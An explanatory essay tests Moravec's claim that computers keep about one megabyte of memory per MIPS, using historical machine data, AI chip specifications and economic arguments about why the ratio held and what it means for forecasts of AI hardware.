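# Memory, processing speed and the falling cost of computation: why their ratio seemed fixed, and what cheaper computing means for AI progress

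## What do "megabytes per MIPS" and "cost per computation" mean?

A computer has a memory, which holds the programs and data in use, and a processor, which works on them. Since the 1940s, memories have grown larger, processors have grown faster, and both have become enormously cheaper. Many forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) assume that these trends will continue. They often use "megabytes per MIPS" for the balance between a machine's memory and its speed, and "cost per computation" for the price of its work, though both terms are less precise than they sound.

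In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) claimed that the ratio of memory to speed had stayed constant throughout the history of computing, at about one megabyte (a million bytes, each big enough for one letter of text) for every million instructions per second (MIPS). Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted to know when a machine could match a person. He estimated the brain's speed at 100 million MIPS, based on robot-vision programs that do roughly the work of the retina, and its memory at 100 million megabytes, based on the number of synapses, the connections between nerve cells. The brain therefore seemed to have the same ratio. If the ratio held, a forecaster could follow one price curve instead of two, and Moravec's curve showed cheap hardware matching the brain in the 2020s. Moravec recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that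 his doctoral adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were sufficient and only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec's answer, in an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson (Moravec and Hanson (1998)), was that human intuition "requires Teraops as well as Terabytes", meaning trillions of operations per second and trillions of bytes.

### Capacity, speed and bandwidth

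The basic laptop in Apple's 2026 *MacBook Air (13-inch, M5)* specification sheet, for example, has 16 gigabytes (GB, billions of bytes) of memory. This capacity is the amount of data that running programs can keep where the processor can reach it quickly. The laptop also has 512 GB of storage, which keeps files when the power is off, but the processor reaches storage far more slowly and engineers do not count it as memory.

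Speed is the number of operations the processor can do in a second. Apple's sheet doesn't give a figure for it, but an unofficial listing, HMC-Tech's *MacBook Air 13 (M5, Early 2026) Specs*, gives 3.23 trillion operations per second for the graphics processor (GPU), the part of the chip that does many calculations at once.

Bandwidth is the rate at which data can travel between memory and processor. The laptop's bandwidth is 153 GB per second, so it needs about a tenth of a second to read its whole memory once. In that time, its GPU could do about 21 operations for every byte that arrives (arithmetic). A program that does fewer than 21 operations per byte therefore leaves the GPU idle part of the time and would not run faster on a faster GPU.

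The difference shows in Apple's tests of language models on two similar laptops, one with the M4 chip and one with the newer M5. The M5 has 28% more memory bandwidth and new circuits for multiplying matrices, the tables of numbers used in most of a neural network's arithmetic. A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before it can write the first token of an answer, it must process the whole prompt, which was 4,096 tokens in this test. It can process these tokens together, so it uses each number fetched from memory in many calculations. The M5 was 3.3 to 4.1 times as fast as the M4 at this stage. The model then writes one token at a time and must fetch its numbers again for each one. At this stage the M5 was only 19% to 27% faster, close to its advantage in bandwidth.

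Memory capacity also limits which models a computer can run, however fast its processor is. One model Apple tested has about eight billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It took up 17.46 GB with 16 binary digits (bits) per parameter and 5.61 GB with four. The 16-bit version does not fit into the basic MacBook Air's memory.

### Why MIPS and FLOP/s are not interchangeable

An instruction is a single step of a program, such as "fetch this number", "add these two" or "jump to another step if the result is zero". MIPS, the old measure of general-purpose processors, is the number of instructions run per second, in millions. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. FLOP/s is the number of these operations done per second, usually written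 with a prefix: tera for a trillion, peta for a thousand trillion, exa for a million trillion.

MIPS can't be converted to FLOP/s at a fixed rate, because some instructions do more work than others. In 1984 Emer and Clark, two engineers at the Digital Equipment Corporation, published *A Characterization of Processor Performance in the VAX-11/780*, which measured one of the company's popular minicomputers while dozens of users, some of them simulated, shared it. Moves, branches and other simple steps made up 84% of the instructions. Floating-point arithmetic and whole-number multiplication and division together made up less than 4%. Yet some of the rare, complicated instructions took a large share of the processing time. The MIPS rating of such a machine is therefore a poor guide to its FLOP/s.

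The industry used the unit loosely. Manufacturers treated the same computer, the VAX-11/780, as a 1-MIPS machine and rated others by how many times faster they ran a given program. The textbook supplement *MIPS, MOPS, and Other FLOPS* recounts that people believed the rating for four years, until Joel Emer measured the VAX-11/780 and found that it actually executed half a million instructions per second. Later VAXes that executed three million instructions per second on some programs therefore counted as 6-MIPS machines.

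MIPS is an even looser measure for specialised hardware. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary chess program needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so Moravec rated Deep Blue at about 3 million MIPS at chess, although it ran at only about 1,000 MIPS as a general-purpose computer.

A FLOP has a clearer definition, but the work it involves also varies, because numbers come in different widths. Scientific programs commonly use 64 bits per number, while AI programs often use 16 or fewer. Narrower numbers are less exact, but they take smaller circuits to multiply and less bandwidth to move. In *Apple vs. Oranges*, Hübner, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured 41 teraFLOP/s on an Nvidia GH200, a processor for supercomputers and AI, when it multiplied matrices of ordinary 32-bit numbers. The same processor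 reached 338 teraFLOP/s with TF32, a less precise format that runs on special matrix circuits.

Processors also usually run slower than their specifications state. The specified speed is a peak, which a chip would reach if all its arithmetic units were busy all the time. To measure actual speed, Hübner and colleagues timed the multiplication of two square matrices with *n* rows each. The answer has *n*² entries, each of which takes *n* multiplications and *n* − 1 additions, so the whole job takes *n*²(2*n* − 1) operations. Dividing that by the time gives the speed in FLOP/s. The GPU of Apple's M4 reached 2.9 teraFLOP/s at best, or 68% of its theoretical peak of 4.26.

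Matrix multiplication is a relatively easy task for memory to keep up with, since it uses each number many times. The supercomputer LineShine, in Shenzhen, has a peak speed of 2.736 exaFLOP/s. TOP500 (2026), the organisation that ranks such machines, credits it with 2.198 exaFLOP/s, or 80% of peak, on Linpack, a test that solves a large set of equations. ScienceBlog describes another test, HPCG, as closer to the memory-intensive calculations of real research. LineShine ranked first on HPCG with 22 petaFLOP/s, according to TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) list, which works out to less than 1% of its peak.

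Peak figures can even rank two machines in the wrong order. Intel announced its i860 chip in 1989 with peak speeds that suggested a lead of more than five to one over computers using the rival R3000 chip. When both were available, the R3000 machine ran a standard set of programs about 15% faster.

### The memory-to-speed ratio and the time constant

To get the memory-to-speed ratio, divide bytes of memory by operations per second. For Moravec's typical machine:

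1 megabyte ÷ 1 MIPS = 1,000,000 bytes ÷ 1,000,000 instructions per second = 1 byte per instruction per second

Moravec also interpreted this number as a length of time. If each instruction handles one byte, a machine with a million bytes of memory needs a million instructions to go through them all, which takes one second at 1 MIPS. He called this the machine's "time constant", roughly the time it takes to run through its memory once. A machine with a thousand megabytes and 1,000 MIPS also takes one second, so the measure works for comparing computers of very different sizes.

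The assumption of one byte per instruction is convenient but inaccurate. Emer and Clark counted about 1.2 reads and writes of data per average instruction (arithmetic), each of up to four bytes. The time constant also depends on which speed rating is used. Their VAXes had 8 megabytes each, which gives 8 seconds at the official 1 MIPS and 16 seconds at the 0.5 MIPS that Emer measured (arithmetic). The time constant is therefore accurate enough to settle arguments about factors of a hundred, and perhaps of ten, but hardly of two.

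For the MacBook Air, the time constant is 16 GB divided by 3.23 teraFLOP/s, which is 0.005 bytes per FLOP/s, or five thousandths of a second. This is much shorter than the tenth of a second the laptop needs to read its memory, because the time constant ignores bandwidth and assumes that data arrive as fast as the processor can use them. It is also two hundred times shorter than Moravec's one second, but that gap is only weak evidence that the ratio has changed, because his figure is based on the instructions of a general-purpose processor and this one on the peak arithmetic of a GPU. Establishing whether the ratio has changed would take historical data that use the same measure throughout.

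### Four costs of computation

"The cost of computation" can mean at least four things. The first is the purchase price of hardware per unit of speed. HMC-Tech lists the MacBook Air at $1,099, which works out to about $340 per teraFLOP/s of peak speed, including the screen and battery. The inverse, speed per dollar, is called price-performance, and for this laptop it is 2.9 billion FLOP/s per dollar. Comparisons across years usually adjust the dollars for inflation. Moravec's cost curve is a measure of this kind, since it plots MIPS per $1,000 of computer.

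Many AI developers rent chips by the hour instead. The rent has to cover electricity, buildings, staff, the owner's profit and the purchase price spread over the chip's useful life. It also rises when chips are scarce, even if the chips have not changed. Calculating the cost per operation requires both the rent and the speed the chip delivers in practice. At a hypothetical rent of $2 an hour, a chip delivering the 338 teraFLOP/s that Hübner and colleagues measured would perform about 600,000 trillion operations per dollar. If the customer's program keeps the chip only half as busy, each operation costs twice as much at the same rent.

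Energy per operation is a physical quantity, which the price of electricity converts into a cost. Hübner and colleagues got 0.33 teraFLOP/s per watt from the M4's GPU. A watt is one joule per second, so each operation took about three trillionths of a joule. The older M3 was slower but more efficient, at 0.46 teraFLOP/s per watt. The comparison is rough, because the power readings are software estimates and the M3 was in a fanless laptop while the M4 was in a desktop. Still, a newer chip can be faster than an older one and use more energy per operation.

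The last measure is the price of a finished result, such as a million words of a language model's output. This is what users pay for, and it can fall while the price of hardware stays the same. One example is the model that Apple's engineers shrank from 17.46 GB to 5.61 GB by storing its parameters in four bits instead of 16. If an M5 laptop with enough memory must read the whole model for every token, its bandwidth allows it to write a million tokens in about 32 hours with the large version and 10 hours with the small one (arithmetic). The same machine produces the text in a third of the time, perhaps with some loss of quality. A commercial price also includes the seller's margin, so it can change for reasons unrelated to computing.

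None of the four is Moore's law, though people often use the name for all of them. Moore's law, named after Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip, the tiny switches that make up its circuits, doubles about every two years. More transistors allow more arithmetic units and memory on a chip, which is a large part of why computation got cheaper. But the law covers only the number of transistors, not their price or how well designers use them. If a new chip has twice the transistors and twice the speed of the old one but sells for twice the price, Moore's law has held but the purchase price per operation per second is unchanged. Computation also started getting cheaper long before chips existed. Moravec estimates that mechanical and electromechanical calculators had made calculation a thousand times faster than hand methods by 1940, before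 anyone had built a transistor.

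## Has the ratio of memory to speed really stayed constant?

Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, supported his claim with a short historical series. The earliest electronic computers had a few thousand bytes of memory and did a few thousand calculations per second. Medium-sized computers in 1980 had a million bytes and did a million calculations per second. Supercomputers reached a billion of each by 1990, and the newest ones in 1998 could do a trillion calculations per second and "can have a trillion bytes of memory". Speed rises several hundred millionfold over the series, while the time constant stays at about one second.

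But the numbers are round, and Moravec attached none of them to a particular machine. "Can have" is also a weaker claim than "have", because most computers accept more memory than their owners buy. A fair test would use the memory and speed of real machines, preferably ones that nobody chose to support the claim.

John McCallum's *CPU Price Performance 1944-2003* is a suitable archive for comparing memory with speed. It lists about 460 computers and processors, many with their memory sizes, and rates them all on the scale that counts a VAX-11/780 as 1 MIPS. The ratings of the oldest machines are reconstructions, since MIPS came into general use only in the 1980s. Most of these are based on Kenneth Knight's study of 225 computers from 1944 to 1963. According to The Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016), Knight estimated operations per second from about 30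 characteristics of each machine, such as how long it took to do arithmetic.

The table below combines McCallum's figures with later ones. The last column is calculated and gives both the ratio of memory to speed, in bytes per operation per second, and the time constant, in seconds.

| Year | Machine | Memory | Speed | Ratio / time constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | UNIVAC I | 0.012 MB* | 0.00019 MIPS | 63 |
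| 1959 | IBM 7090 | 0.16 MB | 0.067 MIPS | 2.4 |
| 1978 | Cray-1 | 8 MB* | 86 MIPS | 0.09 |
| 1983 | VAX-11/780 | 2 MB | 1 MIPS | 2 |
| 1984 | Apple Macintosh | 0.125 MB | 0.5 MIPS | 0.25 |
| 1990 | Dell System 425E | 4 MB | 8.7 MIPS | 0.46 |
| 1999 | ASCI Red | 1,212 GB | 3.2 teraFLOP/s, 64-bit peak | 0.38 |
| 2000 | Dell PW420 | 256 MB | 1,835 MIPS | 0.14 |
| 2012 | Titan | 710 TB* | 27.1 petaFLOP/s, 64-bit peak | 0.026 |
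| 2016 | Nvidia P100 | 16 GB* | 21.2 teraFLOP/s, 16-bit peak | 0.00075 |
| 2017 | Nvidia V100 | 16 GB* | 125 teraFLOP/s, 16-bit peak | 0.00013 |
| 2020 | Nvidia A100 | 40 GB* | 312 teraFLOP/s, 16-bit peak | 0.00013 |
| 2020 | Fugaku | 5,090 TB* | 537 petaFLOP/s, 64-bit peak | 0.009 |
| 2026 | MacBook Air (GPU) | 16 GB | 3.23 teraFLOP/s | 0.005 |

An asterisk marks a standard configuration of the machine or, for the Nvidia chips, the memory size at launch. The MIPS ratings are McCallum's. The peak speeds of Titan, Fugaku and the Nvidia chips come from *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025), a survey of AI hardware.

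### The early machines

The figures for the UNIVAC I, one of the first computers sold commercially, are very uncertain. Its memory held 1,000 words of 12 characters, or 12,000 bytes if a character counts as a byte. (McCallum lists 0.001 megabytes, probably because his source counted words.) At Knight's estimate of 190 instructions per second, the machine needed 63 seconds to run through its memory, which would make it a large exception. But McCallum also lists an addition time of 282 millionths of a second, or about 3,500 additions per second. At that speed the time constant is 3.4 seconds, which is much closer to the ratio implied by Moravec's "few thousand" of each.

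ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, completed in 1945, raises the same difficulty. The textbook supplement *Historical Perspective and Further Reading* describes it as having 20 registers of ten digits each and doing 1,900 additions per second. That is about 100 bytes of memory, far less than a few thousand, and a time constant of a twentieth of a second. McCallum, following Knight, rates ENIAC at only 18 instructions per second, which raises the time constant to more than five seconds. Machines from the 1940s and early 1950s can't confirm or refute Moravec's claim, because ENIAC is either twenty times below his ratio or five times above it, depending on what counts as an operation.

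### The mainframe years

The data for later decades allow a stricter test. McCallum's table has 49 entries for 1983 that include a memory size, from small IBM office machines to large mainframes, and the fastest is about a hundred times as fast as the slowest. Their median ratio, calculated from the table, is 1.7 megabytes per MIPS, and 42 of the 49 lie between 0.5 and 5. Four of the five below that range are Control Data machines, whose memory the table may count in 60-bit words instead of bytes. The 31 entries for 1987 have almost the same median, 1.9, but spread more widely, from 0.3 to 17.

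This is better evidence for Moravec than his own series, because he didn't choose the machines. Its weakness is that buyers could choose how much memory to install, and the table records only the configuration that someone priced. McCallum lists a VAX-11/780 with 2 megabytes in 1983, while the ones Emer and Clark measured at about the same time had 8. Moravec's figures for Apple's early Macintoshes range from a quarter of a megabyte per MIPS to eight, all with equally fast processors. Since the ratio can vary thirtyfold within one product line, a single machine is weak evidence, and the median of a large group is a better guide.

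Engineers at the time treated the ratio as a design rule, usually named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. In *Amdahl law, 1MIPS need 1MB mem & 1Mb/s I/O* (Keating, 1994), an online discussion among engineers, one participant passed on Amdahl's recollections. Amdahl had reportedly found that two megabytes per MIPS was more reasonable than one for the IBM 7090, and that the higher figure still held for the IBM 360 and 370 mainframes he worked on later. McCallum's data fit this well, with ratios of 2.4 for the 7090 and 2.1 for IBM's 3081 of 1981.

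In the same discussion, Lynn Wheeler, who had tuned IBM mainframes since the late 1960s, compared the IBM 360/67 with the 3081. Processing power rose 45-fold between the two machines, while the memory available to users' programs rose 67-fold, from 105 pages of about 4,000 bytes each to 7,000 pages. Memory per unit of speed had therefore increased by about half in a little over a decade, which is small compared with the growth of either quantity.

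The participants agreed much less about what the ratio ought to be. Keating thought ten to one was more appropriate, since a computer needs several instructions to do anything useful with a byte. Another participant quoted a book by Dan Siewiorek and Philip Koopman, which recommended about eight times as much memory as the old rule because modern machines ran many tasks at once. The two recommendations differ by a factor of about 80.

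Gray and Shenoy (2000) reviewed Amdahl's rules for the design of data storage systems in *Rules of Thumb in Data Engineering*. They concluded that the rules needed only slight revision after 35 years, and that the main change was an increase in memory per MIPS. By the end of the century, then, Amdahl's ratio of memory to speed was, if anything, too low.

In personal computers, however, the ratio was already falling. A 1987 Dell had 0.47 megabytes per MIPS and a 1990 model had 0.46, but the 2000 Dell in the table had 0.14 and a 2001 model had 0.10. McCallum also lists an IBM server from 2000, the M80, with 4,096 megabytes and 1,086 MIPS. Its ratio of 3.8 is 27 times that of the Dell from the same year. Gray and Shenoy's conclusion fits the server, which keeps large amounts of data in memory to avoid waiting for disks, but it does not fit desktop machines, at least in the configurations that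 McCallum recorded.

### When supercomputers departed from the ratio

Supercomputers did not follow the rule consistently even before 1990. The Cray-1, the best-known supercomputer of the 1970s, could hold about a million 64-bit words, or 8 megabytes. McCallum rates it at 86 MIPS, so it had about a twentieth as much memory per MIPS as the typical 1983 machine. Moravec's series includes supercomputers only from 1990 onwards, so it leaves out the Cray-1.

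Moravec's figures for the late 1990s hold up better. ASCI Red, which Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories, was the world's fastest computer when his book came out. TOP500's *ASCI Red* page records a peak of 1.83 teraFLOP/s in 1997, and faster processors had raised that to 3.2 by 1999. The final machine had 1,212 gigabytes of memory. Its ratio of memory to speed was 0.38 at peak speed, 0.51 at the 2.38 teraFLOP/s that TOP500 lists for the Linpack test, and 0.65 on McCallum's MIPS scale (arithmetic). This machine actually had Moravec's "trillion bytes", and his figure was correct to within a factor of three on any of the three ratings.

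Sandia's next large machine, Red Storm, had nearly the same ratio of memory to speed. In Route Fifty's *Red Storm to rise at Energy lab* (2002), William Camp, who led the project, said it would have about 10 terabytes of memory. Sandia National Laboratories' *Red Storm to be assembled in New Mexico* gives its speed as 41.5 teraFLOP/s, which makes the ratio 0.24. Later upgrades made it about seven times as fast, at 284 teraFLOP/s, and increased its memory to 75 terabytes, for a ratio of 0.26.

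The ratio had clearly fallen by 2012, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory put Titan into service. Titan's ratio was 0.026, a tenth of Red Storm's, and the drop came from its GPUs. Each of its 18,688 nodes had one ordinary processor and one Nvidia GPU. The ordinary processor had 32 gigabytes of memory and a peak speed of 0.14 teraFLOP/s, a ratio of 0.23, almost the same as in earlier machines. The GPU had 6 gigabytes and 1.31 teraFLOP/s, a ratio of 0.005. The GPUs supplied 90% of the machine's speed but less than a sixth of its memory.

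The ratio can also fall without GPUs, as it did in Fugaku, the Japanese machine that became the world's fastest in 2020. Its 158,976 processors run ordinary programs, but each has circuits that do many arithmetic operations at once and only 32 gigabytes of memory. Fugaku's ratio is 0.009, about a fortieth of ASCI Red's. Between the two machines, peak speed rose about 170,000-fold and memory about 4,200-fold.

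Among these machines, the ratio was still roughly constant in the 2000s, had fallen tenfold by 2012, and had fallen further by 2020. A larger sample might move the dates by a few years, but the choice of machines can't explain so large a fall, since all four speeds are 64-bit peaks and all four memories are totals for the whole machine.

### AI chips

AI chips moved much further from the ratio. The GPU in Titan is an early example, since researchers also used chips of its generation to train neural networks. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* lists this GPU's speed with 32-bit numbers as 3.5 teraFLOP/s, which gives a ratio of 0.0017. The P100 of 2016 had a ratio of 0.00075 with 16-bit numbers, less than half as high.

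The sharpest drop came a year later, when Nvidia launched the V100. It had the same 16 gigabytes of memory as the P100, but new circuits for multiplying matrices raised the peak speed from 21.2 to 125 teraFLOP/s, so the ratio fell almost sixfold. It then stopped falling for a while. The first A100 had 2.5 times the V100's memory and 2.5 times its speed, so its ratio was the same, about 0.00013. In theory, the A100 can do one operation for every byte of its memory in about 0.13 milliseconds, roughly 3,000 times as quickly as ASCI Red.

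Part of the difference comes from the size of the numbers used in the speed ratings. ASCI Red's rating is for 64-bit numbers, which take up eight bytes each, while the A100's is for 16-bit numbers, which take up two. If we measure memory by how many numbers of the rated size it can hold, ASCI Red had room for 0.047 numbers per operation per second and the A100 has room for 0.000064, which shrinks the gap from 3,000-fold to about 740-fold. The V100 and A100 speeds are also peaks for the chips' matrix circuits. Programs that can't use those circuits run slower, so the chips have more memory relative to speed when running them.

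Another part comes from comparing a chip with a whole computer. A GPU sits in a server that has memory of its own. Nvidia's DGX-1 server of 2016 had eight P100s, with 128 gigabytes between them, plus 512 gigabytes of ordinary memory. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* lists the server at 170 teraFLOP/s, so its ratio was 0.004 with both kinds of memory counted, five times that of a single P100. The GPUs reach the ordinary memory far more slowly than their own, and a program that depends on it will seldom come near peak speed. Even with all the memory counted, the DGX-1's ratio is a hundred times lower than ASCI Red's.

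The review *AI and Memory Wall* (2024) attributes the imbalance to designers' choice to concentrate on peak arithmetic, often at the expense of the memory system. Moravec had anticipated machines with this imbalance, and he limited his claim to computers that interact with people at human speed. He noted that audio and video processors, and the controllers of high-performance aircraft, had many MIPS for each megabyte, while time-lapse security cameras and automatic data libraries had many megabytes for each MIPS.

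### How much does "constant" allow?

The ratio has not stayed strictly constant. From the UNIVAC I to ASCI Red, speed rose about ten billionfold on McCallum's MIPS scale, while memory rose about a hundred millionfold. On average, each tenfold increase in speed came with a little over six times as much memory, or about eight times as much if the UNIVAC's speed is measured in additions per second. Memory seems to have lagged slightly behind speed over that half century, although the uncertainty about the UNIVAC makes even that doubtful. In Wheeler's mainframes and Gray and Shenoy's servers, memory grew faster than speed.

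The claim that the ratio stayed constant holds up much better when read loosely. If memory and speed had grown independently, their ratio could have drifted by factors of millions while speed rose ten billionfold. Instead, most computers from the late 1950s to 2000 stayed within a hundredfold range, between 0.1 and 10 megabytes per MIPS. The typical machine of the 1980s was near the middle, at about two. Moravec omitted the Cray-1, and his examples fit the pattern more neatly than the full history does, but the pattern was real.

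Whether the ratio has stayed constant depends on which processor one counts. The table's figure for the MacBook Air is for its GPU, so it can't be compared with McCallum's MIPS figures. For general-purpose processors, a rough estimate can be based on the Dell of 2000, which delivered 1,835 MIPS from one processor running at a billion cycles per second. If a current laptop has ten such processors, each running four times as fast and doing the same amount of work per cycle, it would deliver about 73,000 MIPS. With 16 gigabytes of memory, its ratio would be 0.2. Modern processors do several times more work per cycle, so the real figure is probably below 0.1. That is about twenty times lower than the typical machine of 1983 and just outside the old band.

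Much of the claim therefore holds if we count only general-purpose processors. But this excludes the machines that now do most AI computation, which matter most for Moravec's comparison with the brain. If one FLOP counts as one instruction, a single A100 has three times the speed he estimated for the brain, but only 1/2,500 of the memory.

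## Why would memory and speed grow in proportion?

Nothing in the design of a computer ties the size of its memory to the speed of its processor, and manufacturers have sold machines with large memories and slow processors as well as machines with small memories and fast ones. Yet for forty years the ratio of memory to speed in most computers stayed within the same hundredfold range. The reason matters for forecasting, because the ratio should last if it comes from the way people use computers, but should change if it comes from prices and those prices change.

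### Buyers and the next dollar

Moravec thought that customers kept the ratio steady by asking whether their next dollar would be better spent on speed or on memory. His example is the early Apple Macintosh, which kept the same half-MIPS processor through several models while its memory grew. The original 1984 model, with an eighth of a megabyte, was considered very fast but could run only small programs. The "fat Mac", with half a megabyte, ran larger programs at a tolerable speed. The Mac Plus, with one megabyte, verged on slow, and the four-megabyte Mac Classic was intolerably slow. Apple soon put processors ten times as fast into the same case. Moravec considered the fat Mac the best balanced, with a time constant of one second.

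A buyer with too little memory gains a lot from another megabyte and little from a faster processor. As the memory grows, the next megabyte becomes less useful, until a dollar spent on either brings the same benefit. To see where that point lies, let M be memory, S speed, and usefulness

U = (aMʳ + bSʳ)^(1/r)

where a and b are the weights of memory and speed, and r = 1 − 1/s. The number s is the elasticity of substitution, an economist's measure of how easily one thing can stand in for another. A little more memory adds usefulness in proportion to aMʳ⁻¹, and a little more speed in proportion to bSʳ⁻¹. The money is well spent when the ratio of these two gains equals the ratio of the two prices. Solving for M/S gives

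M/S = k × (price of speed ÷ price of memory)ˢ

where k = (a/b)ˢ depends on the work the machine does. If s is zero, memory and speed are like left and right shoes, and extra units of one are useless without the other. If s is one, buyers always spend the same share of their budget on memory.

Suppose the best machine today has one megabyte per MIPS, and memory and speed both become a hundred times cheaper. Their relative price has not changed, so the best ratio is still one, whatever the value of s. The same money buys a hundred times as much of each. If instead speed becomes a hundred times cheaper but memory only ten times, the best ratio depends on s. It falls to 0.79 megabytes per MIPS if s is 0.1, a change too small to notice in the historical data, and to 0.1 if s is one.

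Moravec's argument therefore works only if the relative prices of memory and speed are stable or if one can hardly replace the other. Otherwise, sensible buyers would change the ratio.

### What a byte and an instruction cost

Engineers could often save processor time by using more memory, so the relative price of the two mattered in practice. Gray and Putzolu (1985), in *The 5 Minute Rule for Trading Memory for Disc Accesses*, worked out an exchange rate from prices at Tandem Computers, where they worked. They assumed $5,000 for a megabyte of memory and $50,000 for one MIPS of speed, and concluded that a programmer should use up to five bytes to save one instruction per second. The correct figure is ten bytes, because at those prices a byte costs half a cent and an instruction per second costs five cents. Gray and Putzolu (1987) corrected the error in the published version, whose title ends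 with "The 10 Byte Rule for Trading Memory for CPU Time".

One of their examples is operating system code that checks a yes-or-no flag a thousand times a second. If eight flags share a byte, the processor needs an extra instruction each time to pick out the right one. Giving each flag its own byte saves those thousand instructions per second, which are worth 10,000 bytes at the corrected rate. The change uses only about 90 more bytes with a hundred programs running.

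How much memory was worth buying for a given speed depended on the work and the price of disks, so the exchange rate is not a recommended ratio of memory to speed. At Tandem's prices, a machine with the 1983 median of 1.7 megabytes per MIPS would have cost $50,000 for each MIPS and $8,500 for the accompanying memory. One customer wanted to keep a 500-megabyte database entirely in memory, which would have taken about 60 processors with 10 megabytes each. The same number of processors with 2 megabytes each, plus extra disks, could do the job for $1 million less, although the average response would take 0.3 seconds instead of 0.15. A compromise that kept only the busiest 4% of the data in memory was cheaper still.

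Some researchers thought buyers were spending too little on memory. Rogers, Garcia-Molina and Park (1987), in *Performance Through Memory*, measured the needs of various applications and found that several important ones would benefit more from extra memory than from a faster processor. Garcia-Molina, Lipton and Valdes (1984), in *A Massive Memory Machine*, proposed a computer with tens of billions of bytes and argued that, even with a fairly slow processor, it could beat every supercomputer on problems limited by memory. But ten billion bytes would have cost $50 million at Tandem's price (arithmetic), which helps explain why buyers were slow to change the ratio.

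By the late 1990s the exchange rate between memory and speed depended on the type of computer. In *The Five-Minute Rule Ten Years Later*, Gray and Graefe (1997) estimated that one instruction per second cost as much as one byte of memory on personal computers, ten bytes on minicomputers and about a thousand on mainframes, whose processors they considered overpriced. The mainframe prices they quote, $130 per megabyte and $10,000 per MIPS, give 77 bytes instead. A blogger's estimate, reported in Slashdot's *Memory vs. Disk vs. CPU* 35 years after Gray and Putzolu's report, was again about one byte.

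These prices allow a crude estimate of s. Between Tandem's machines of 1985 and the personal computers of 1997, speed became about ten times cheaper relative to memory. The ratio fell twelvefold between the median machine of 1983 and a Dell desktop of 2000, which would make s about one, but that comparison mixes large shared machines with a desktop that does different work. Among Dell's own computers, the ratio fell only about 3.4-fold between 1987 and 2000. If relative prices for personal computers also shifted tenfold in that time, which is a guess, s would be about a half. Both estimates are well above zero. If they are roughly right, buyers responded to relative prices, and the ratio could stay steady only while relative prices were steady.

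### Answers in about a second

Moravec also had an explanation that doesn't depend on prices. He called the usual time constant of one second "a nice human interval". Someone at a keyboard will wait about a second for an answer, but gains little if it arrives in a hundredth of a second. If a program has to look through most of its data to produce the answer, a 1-MIPS machine can use about a megabyte before the wait becomes annoying. On a machine ten times as fast, the user would probably rather work with ten times as much data than get the same answer in a tenth of a second. Memory therefore grows with speed, and the ratio between them depends on human patience. This is a reason for s in the formula to be close to zero, because adding only memory makes the program too slow, and users don't notice the difference if only speed increases.

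Moravec's exceptions fit this explanation. A video processor has to finish each picture in about a thirtieth of a second. At 1,000 MIPS and one byte per instruction, it can get through only 33 megabytes in that time, so it has little use for 1,000 megabytes of memory. A time-lapse camera that takes one picture a minute has the whole minute to go through its memory, so it could use 60 megabytes per MIPS. Moravec extended the idea to living things. He guessed that flying insects, which react a few times faster than people, have more MIPS than megabytes, and that plants might turn out to remember a lot and process it slowly. He also thought computers seemed to match the brain's ratio because people configure them to work at a human pace.

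But most programs don't go through all their memory to produce each answer. A word processor with a long document open changes one line at a time. The one-second argument may explain why a Macintosh had the memory it did, but it can't explain the mainframes, which include many of the machines that followed the pattern most closely. The IBM 7090 of 1959 ran jobs in batches, and its users typically collected the printed results hours later, but its ratio was about the same as that of the interactive machines of the 1980s.

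### How Amdahl arrived at his rule

Mainframe designers justified the ratio differently, by saying that Amdahl had studied what programs needed. Flynn, who worked at Amdahl Corporation, telephoned Amdahl to check this after an argument about Amdahl's rule in an online newsgroup (Flynn 1991, *Amdahl's Rule*).

Only one of the rule's two parts came from measurement. Amdahl and his colleagues had studied customers' work on IBM's 709 and 7090 computers, and found that programs moved about one bit of data in or out of the machine for every instruction. A two-month study at the Livermore laboratory compared day and night, and gave 1.01 bits per instruction for one and 1.1 to 1.2 for the other, though Flynn wasn't sure which was which. This became the rule of one megabit per second of input and output for each MIPS. The other part, one megabyte of memory per MIPS, was "influenced by the cost of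 memory for the 709 series", in Flynn's words, so the most famous version of the constant ratio partly reflected memory prices in the late 1950s.

Amdahl's later figure of two megabytes has better support. He told Flynn that the need for it became clear when IBM's 370 mainframes ran into a limit on their memory. These machines used 24-bit addresses, so they could address only 2²⁴ bytes, or 16 megabytes. Once they had that much, faster processors got no more work done. At two megabytes per MIPS, the limit would begin to matter at about 8 MIPS. This is the nearest thing to an experiment in the history of the ratio, since speed kept rising while memory could not, and the result was what we would expect if s were close to zero.

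That seems to contradict the estimates of a half to one, but memory and speed are probably poor substitutes in the year a machine is installed and much better ones over a decade. Customers who bought a faster 370 kept running the programs they already had. Over ten or twenty years, programmers can redesign their software to use whatever has become cheap, as Gray and Putzolu did with their flags.

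The rule became more widely known than the evidence for it. Warnock (1988), in *Re: Amdahl's law(s)*, recalled that it was meant for IBM's 360 instructions and for business programs, "mostly big sorting jobs". He advised adding memory for machines with simpler instructions, whose programs take up more space, and for computers that many people share. He also misremembered the input and output figure as one byte per instruction, eight times the correct figure of one bit. Keating's discussion thread opens with a student quoting the rule from a standard textbook as the "Amdahl-Case law", with no mention of business programs.

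Designers also used such rules where they had no measurements. *Balance in machine architecture* (1992), a paper from Fermilab on computers for particle physics, describes the best ratio of power to memory as "highly problem dependent". Nobody yet knew how large the calculations had to be, so designers had to rely on best guesses, rules of thumb and researchers' opinions. If enough of them used the same rule of thumb, their machines would have followed its ratio whether or not it was the best one.

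### Memory and processors from the same process

The prices of memory and speed may have moved together for a technical reason. Manufacturers make both DRAM and processors by printing fine patterns of transistors on silicon. If a new printing process halves the width of every feature, four times as many memory cells or arithmetic transistors fit into the same area. A byte and an instruction per second then become cheaper at similar rates. With relative prices stable, buyers would choose the same ratio of memory to speed whatever the value of s.

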